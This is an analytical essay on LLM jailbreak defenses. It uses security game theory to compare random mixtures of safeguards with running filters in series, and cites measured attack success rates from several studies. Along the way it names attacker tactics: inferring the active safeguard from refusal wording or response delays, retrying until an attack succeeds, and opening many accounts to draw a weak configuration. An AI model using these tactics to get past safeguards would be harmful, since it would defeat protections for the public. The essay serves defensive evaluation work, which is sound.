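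Payoffs are easier to set here than in airport security. A jailbreaker who wants a particular harmful answer cares mainly about which prompt will get it, so the provider can base payoffs on success rates alone. If some answers are much more dangerous than others, the provider can solve a separate game for each kind of request. But it has to measure the success rates, and remeasure them whenever it changes the model.

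The assumption that failure is costly mostly doesn't hold, because a jailbreaker can usually try again at once.

A few skilled people search for jailbreaks and many others copy what they publish, so no single attacker both finds the best attack and carries it out. The searchers can pool their results to learn about every configuration, while a typical copier has one prompt and one account. A mixture of safeguards may therefore do little against the searchers but still stop many of the copiers.

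The random choice of safeguard is secret at first, but an attacker can infer it from response times, just as from the wording of refusals. In tests for the 2026 survey, defenses added average delays of 0.2 to almost 30 seconds. A provider that mixes fast and slow safeguards would have to delay the fast answers to hide the difference, and would lose the time that the fast safeguards save.

### Two filters

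Suppose a provider has two filters and knows of three jailbreaks, A, B and U. Filter 1 lets them through with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, and filter 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. If the provider uses filter 1 with probability *x*, A succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.5*x* and B with probability 0.5 − 0.4*x*. These are equal when *x* is 4/9, or about 44%:

| Defense | A | B | U | Best attack |
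|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 on every request | 60% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Filter 2 on every request | 10% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Filter 1 on 44% of requests, filter 2 on the rest | 32% | 32% | 20% | 32% |
| Both filters on every request | at most 10% | at most 10% | at most 20% | at most 20% |

Mixing cuts the attacker's best success rate from 50% to 32%. Running both filters in series, so that a request has to pass each of them, cuts it to at most 20%, because an attack can't pass both filters more often than it passes whichever filter blocks it more often. If the filters err independently, the highest rate is 6%.

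Unlike the series, the mixture also depends on secrecy. An attacker who can tell which filter he faces will use A against filter 1 and B against filter 2. He then succeeds 54% of the time, which is worse for the provider than always using filter 2.

Mixing is therefore useful only where running every filter is too slow, too expensive or blocks too many honest requests. Suppose there are two filters, and each takes one second and wrongly blocks 4% of honest requests. Choosing one at random for each request takes one second and blocks 4%, while running one after the other takes two seconds and may block up to 8%. Running both at the same time would avoid the extra delay, but would not reduce the computation or the wrongful refusals.

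A provider can also include "both filters" as an option in the mixture. If it runs both on half of all requests, filter 1 alone on 22% and filter 2 alone on 28%, A and B succeed at most 21% of the time. This is nearly as good as running both filters on every request, and it takes a quarter less filtering.

None of these defenses stops someone who can keep trying. If every attempt is independent, ten attempts raise the attacker's chance of at least one success from 32% to 98% against the mixture, and raise the limit on that chance from 20% to 89% against the series.

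### What measured success rates imply

Published tests of safeguards contain tables much like the one for the two filters, so the same calculation can show whether mixing would have helped. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) published one such table in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a different survey from the 2026 one. ("SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for survey papers.) They tested 13 versions of guardrails, which are safeguards outside the model, against nine attacks on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model.

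One attack, X-Teaming, succeeded at least 64% of the time against every guardrail. Its success rate was lowest, at 64%, against GradientCuff, where no other attack succeeded more than 36% of the time. The lower and upper bounds on the game's value are therefore both 64%, and no mixture can beat always using GradientCuff. X-Teaming adjusts its prompts to the guardrail it faces, so drawing a new guardrail for every query might make it less effective, which the table doesn't measure. But mixing also adds nothing when X-Teaming is excluded, because a different guardrail then does best alone, with a worst-case attack success rate of 11%.

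The 2026 survey's results for Mistral 7B, another small model, are more favorable to mixing. Two of its five defenses have different weaknesses. CircuitBreaker retrains the model, and Hidden State Guard is a filter that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a language model's internal activity. The survey reports how much each defense reduces the success of 13 attacks. Combining those reductions with the success rates on the undefended model gives:

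| Defense | ActorBreaker attack | PAIR attack | Best of all 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitBreaker | 28% | 43% | 43% |
| Hidden State Guard | 52% | 3% | 52% |
| CircuitBreaker 77% of the time, Hidden State Guard 23% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| CircuitBreaker always, Hidden State Guard added on 37% of requests | at most 28% | at most 28% | at most 28% |

Mixing the two defenses lowers the best attack's success rate by about ten percentage points. The last row is better because CircuitBreaker adds only 0.2 seconds to a request, so there is little reason to leave it out. Hidden State Guard adds 3.2 seconds, but running it on 37% of requests gives the same guaranteed limit on attack success as running it on all of them, and cuts the average delay from 3.4 seconds to 1.4. This calculation assumes that the filter works equally well in front of the retrained model, which the survey did not test.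 It also excludes attacks designed against the mixture.

A larger test in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) also supports running safeguards together. The paper compared 15 defenses against 19 attacks and included combinations of defenses that act at different stages, such as changing the input and then checking the output. No single defense was best against every attack, but well-chosen combinations blocked many attacks with little loss of usefulness. The attackers had a limited number of queries and could send only one message per conversation, so the combinations may do less well against people who can hold a long conversation.

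Providers can't predict how well a combination of safeguards will work by multiplying their success rates, because safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ran one attack twice against an unprotected model and found that it succeeded on much the same requests both times, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of the seven safeguards it tested had a measurably higher correlation. Excluding pairs that included the guard model, controlling for how easily the unprotected model gave each harmful answer removed 71% of the association between safeguards. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from some requests being easier than others, so adding a different kind of filter may not remove it.

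The same study gives a reason not to trust a table based on one attack. The guard model that held the main attack to a 3% success rate let a second kind of attack succeed 19% of the time, even though the second had one thirtieth of the search budget.

### Safeguards that help the attacker

Security games assume that a guard never makes a target easier to attack. Some safeguards for language models violate this assumption. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defenses, one at a time, on six open-weight models. They measured how often each model complied with unsafe requests that contained no jailbreak. In 22 of the 65 defense-model pairs, the defended model complied with more of these requests than the undefended one.

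Some of these increases are probably noise. LlamaGuard, which checks the model's output and should only be able to block it, appeared to raise acceptance on one model from 18% to 20%. Other increases are too large to be noise. A defense that rewords each request before the model answers raised acceptance on Llama 3.1 8B from 7.5% to 31.5%, perhaps because the new wording kept the harmful aim but sounded more innocent. Telling the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness cut acceptance on a DeepSeek model from 18% to 7.5%, the best result of any defense on that model, but raised it on Llama from 7.5% to 26%.

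In Wang and colleagues' data, SmoothLLM caused an even larger jump, raising the success rate of an attack called ActorAttack on Llama 3 8B from 23% to 89%. SmoothLLM is itself a randomized defense, which makes several randomly altered copies of a request and takes a vote on the answers. Across all nine attacks, the average success rate on this model was 30% with SmoothLLM and 24% without any guardrail.

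Such failures can weaken both a mixture of safeguards and a series of them. In a mixture, attackers can look for a configuration that backfires. In a series, the guarantee that no attack does better than it would against the strictest filter holds only if each safeguard does nothing but block. A safeguard that rewrites the request could disguise it from a filter that would otherwise have caught it. Providers therefore need to test the exact combination of safeguards on the exact model they plan to use.

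Strict safeguards can also block honest users. Self-Defend, the defense that accepted the fewest unsafe requests in Zhang and colleagues' tests, refused more than half of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests on one model. That makes it impractical to use on every conversation. Using it on one conversation in ten would limit the refusals but leave the other nine without its protection.

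### Experiments with changing defenses

Only a few researchers have tested moving-target defense on language models. Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) made an early attempt in *Jailbreaker in Jail*. Their system collects answers from several chatbots, filters out the unsafe and unhelpful ones, and picks randomly from the rest. In a test with eight chatbots of the time, it cut the success rate of known attack prompts from 37.5% to 0% and the refusal rate from 50% to 0%.

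The filter could explain both results without randomness. A system that always returned the first answer to pass the filter would also avoid unsafe answers and refusals. The system also needs several answers before it can choose one, so it loses the main advantage of mixing, which is not having to run everything.

Two of the same researchers then tried an approach that uses a single model and takes less computation. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) randomly changes the model's system prompt and its decoding settings, which control how much chance affects each word choice. The defender first tests almost 4,000 combinations of decoding settings on harmful requests and assigns each a probability. For each new request, the defender draws one combination and one of several versions of the system prompt.

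According to the paper, its defense reduced attack success "from 74% to as low as 0%". The 74% is the success rate of one attack against a competing defense that had made the model more vulnerable. The same attack succeeded 10% of the time without a defense. Averaged over the paper's five models and four attacks, the success rate fell from about 9% without a defense to about 4% with the paper's defense.

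Randomness itself seems to have contributed little. When Chen and colleagues changed the decoding settings at random without choosing them carefully, attacks succeeded 15% of the time on average, compared with 16% with one fixed setting. The improvement must have come mostly from the choice of settings and instructions, and a provider could use the best of these all the time.

The paper also has errors that make its details hard to trust. Two tables list the same four success rates for the full defense on one model but assign them to different attacks. As printed, the algorithm gives lower probabilities to settings under which the model refused harmful requests more often, the opposite of what a defender wants. The attack prompts came from earlier work, and nobody adapted them to the changing defense.

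*LLM salting* gives each deployment its own altered copy of a model. The name comes from password storage, where adding a random "salt" to each password stops thieves from using one precomputed table against every account. In *Locking it down*, Vörös describes a version developed at the security company Sophos. Earlier research found a direction in a model's internal activity that is closely linked to refusing. Salting retrains the model to refuse harmful requests without relying on that direction.

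Vörös tested two small models, each with 300 jailbreak prompts that had always worked on the original model. Roughly half of the prompts still worked after ordinary retraining or new standing instructions. Salting cut the success rate to 2.75% on Llama 2 7B and 1.35% on Vicuna 7B, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. This is strong evidence that salting stops prompts made for the unsalted model, at least for the one kind of attack tested.

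However, attackers would soon replace those prompts with new ones made against a salted copy, and the test does not show whether these would also work on other salted copies. A password salt works because it is different for every account, but the training method that Vörös describes pushes the model away from the same direction every time, with nothing random for each copy. Two salted copies might therefore be nearly as alike as two unsalted ones.

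Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, use leader-follower game theory more directly, but without randomizing. In their model, the defender responds to a prompt, and the attacker sees the response before choosing the next prompt. Their defense, the Purple Agent, simulates how an attacker might continue from a safe prompt. It stores every prompt that has led to a jailbreak, real or simulated, and blocks any new prompt with nearly the same meaning.

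The attacker in their tests was a search program that used the model's responses to decide what to try next, so it was more adaptive than the attackers in the other three experiments. Over 200 rounds against DeepSeek-V3, the average number of successful jailbreaks fell from 79.0 to 39.4. The benefit was smaller for Llama 3.1 70B, where the average fell from 33.8 to 27.2 over 100 rounds.

Halving the number of jailbreaks doesn't help much if an attacker needs only one, and on DeepSeek-V3 the attacker still succeeded about once every five rounds. Han and Zhu argue that the defense is precise because it blocked only about 19 prompts per run. But these runs contained no requests from honest users, so we can't tell from them how many the defense would wrongly block. The model's payoffs also ignore wrongly blocked requests. The defender loses 1 for a jailbreak and nothing for blocking a prompt,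 so refusing everything would be a perfect strategy.

### The reach of a published jailbreak

The best argument for mixing safeguards is that a copied jailbreak would no longer work everywhere. Vörös points out that many organizations use the same few models with little customization, so an attacker can prepare one jailbreak and reuse it against all of them.

Suppose 10,000 people each try a published jailbreak once. If every user has the same configuration and the jailbreak always works on it, all 10,000 succeed. If the provider has assigned users at random to five configurations and the jailbreak works on only one, 2,000 succeed. If it also works 30% of the time on each of the other four, 4,400 succeed. For most kinds of misuse, preventing more than half of the harmful answers would be well worthwhile.

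Failed attempts to copy a jailbreak also help the provider find it. With one configuration, 10,000 successful jailbreaks may leave no refusals in the provider's records, but with five configurations, only one of which is broken, there would be thousands of refusals of almost identical prompts. The provider could then withdraw the broken configuration and move its users to another while it repaired the flaw, without interrupting the service.

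Mixing also wastes jailbreakers' time. A prompt that works for one may fail for others, who can't easily tell whether they face a different configuration or have made a mistake. To publish something that works for everyone, they need either a universal attack or a separate jailbreak for each configuration.

### The case against mixing

The strongest objection to mixing safeguards is that a provider can usually run them all together. In the two-filter example, running both filters in series beats mixing them against every kind of attacker, including one who knows exactly how the system works. If running every safeguard is too slow or expensive, the provider can run the fast, cheap ones on every request and randomize only the others. If it causes too many false refusals, the provider can make each filter less strict and still run them all.

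Mixing also helps least against the most dangerous people. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one good answer and can open many accounts, hoping to draw a weak configuration. Cutting the number of successful copiers from 10,000 to 2,000 is not very reassuring if any one of the 2,000 could cause a disaster.

Providers would also have to find configurations that differ enough to be worth mixing, and easily made variants of a single model usually don't. Each new configuration takes work that could have gone into improving the best one. Honest users would get inconsistent answers to the same question, and evaluators would have to test every configuration instead of one.

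A provider should run every safeguard that works on requests where a single harmful answer could do great damage, even if this slows responses and means refusing some honest users. It can reasonably save money by running its expensive filters on a random share of requests when the harm comes from thousands of people copying the same trick, such as a prompt for writing spam.
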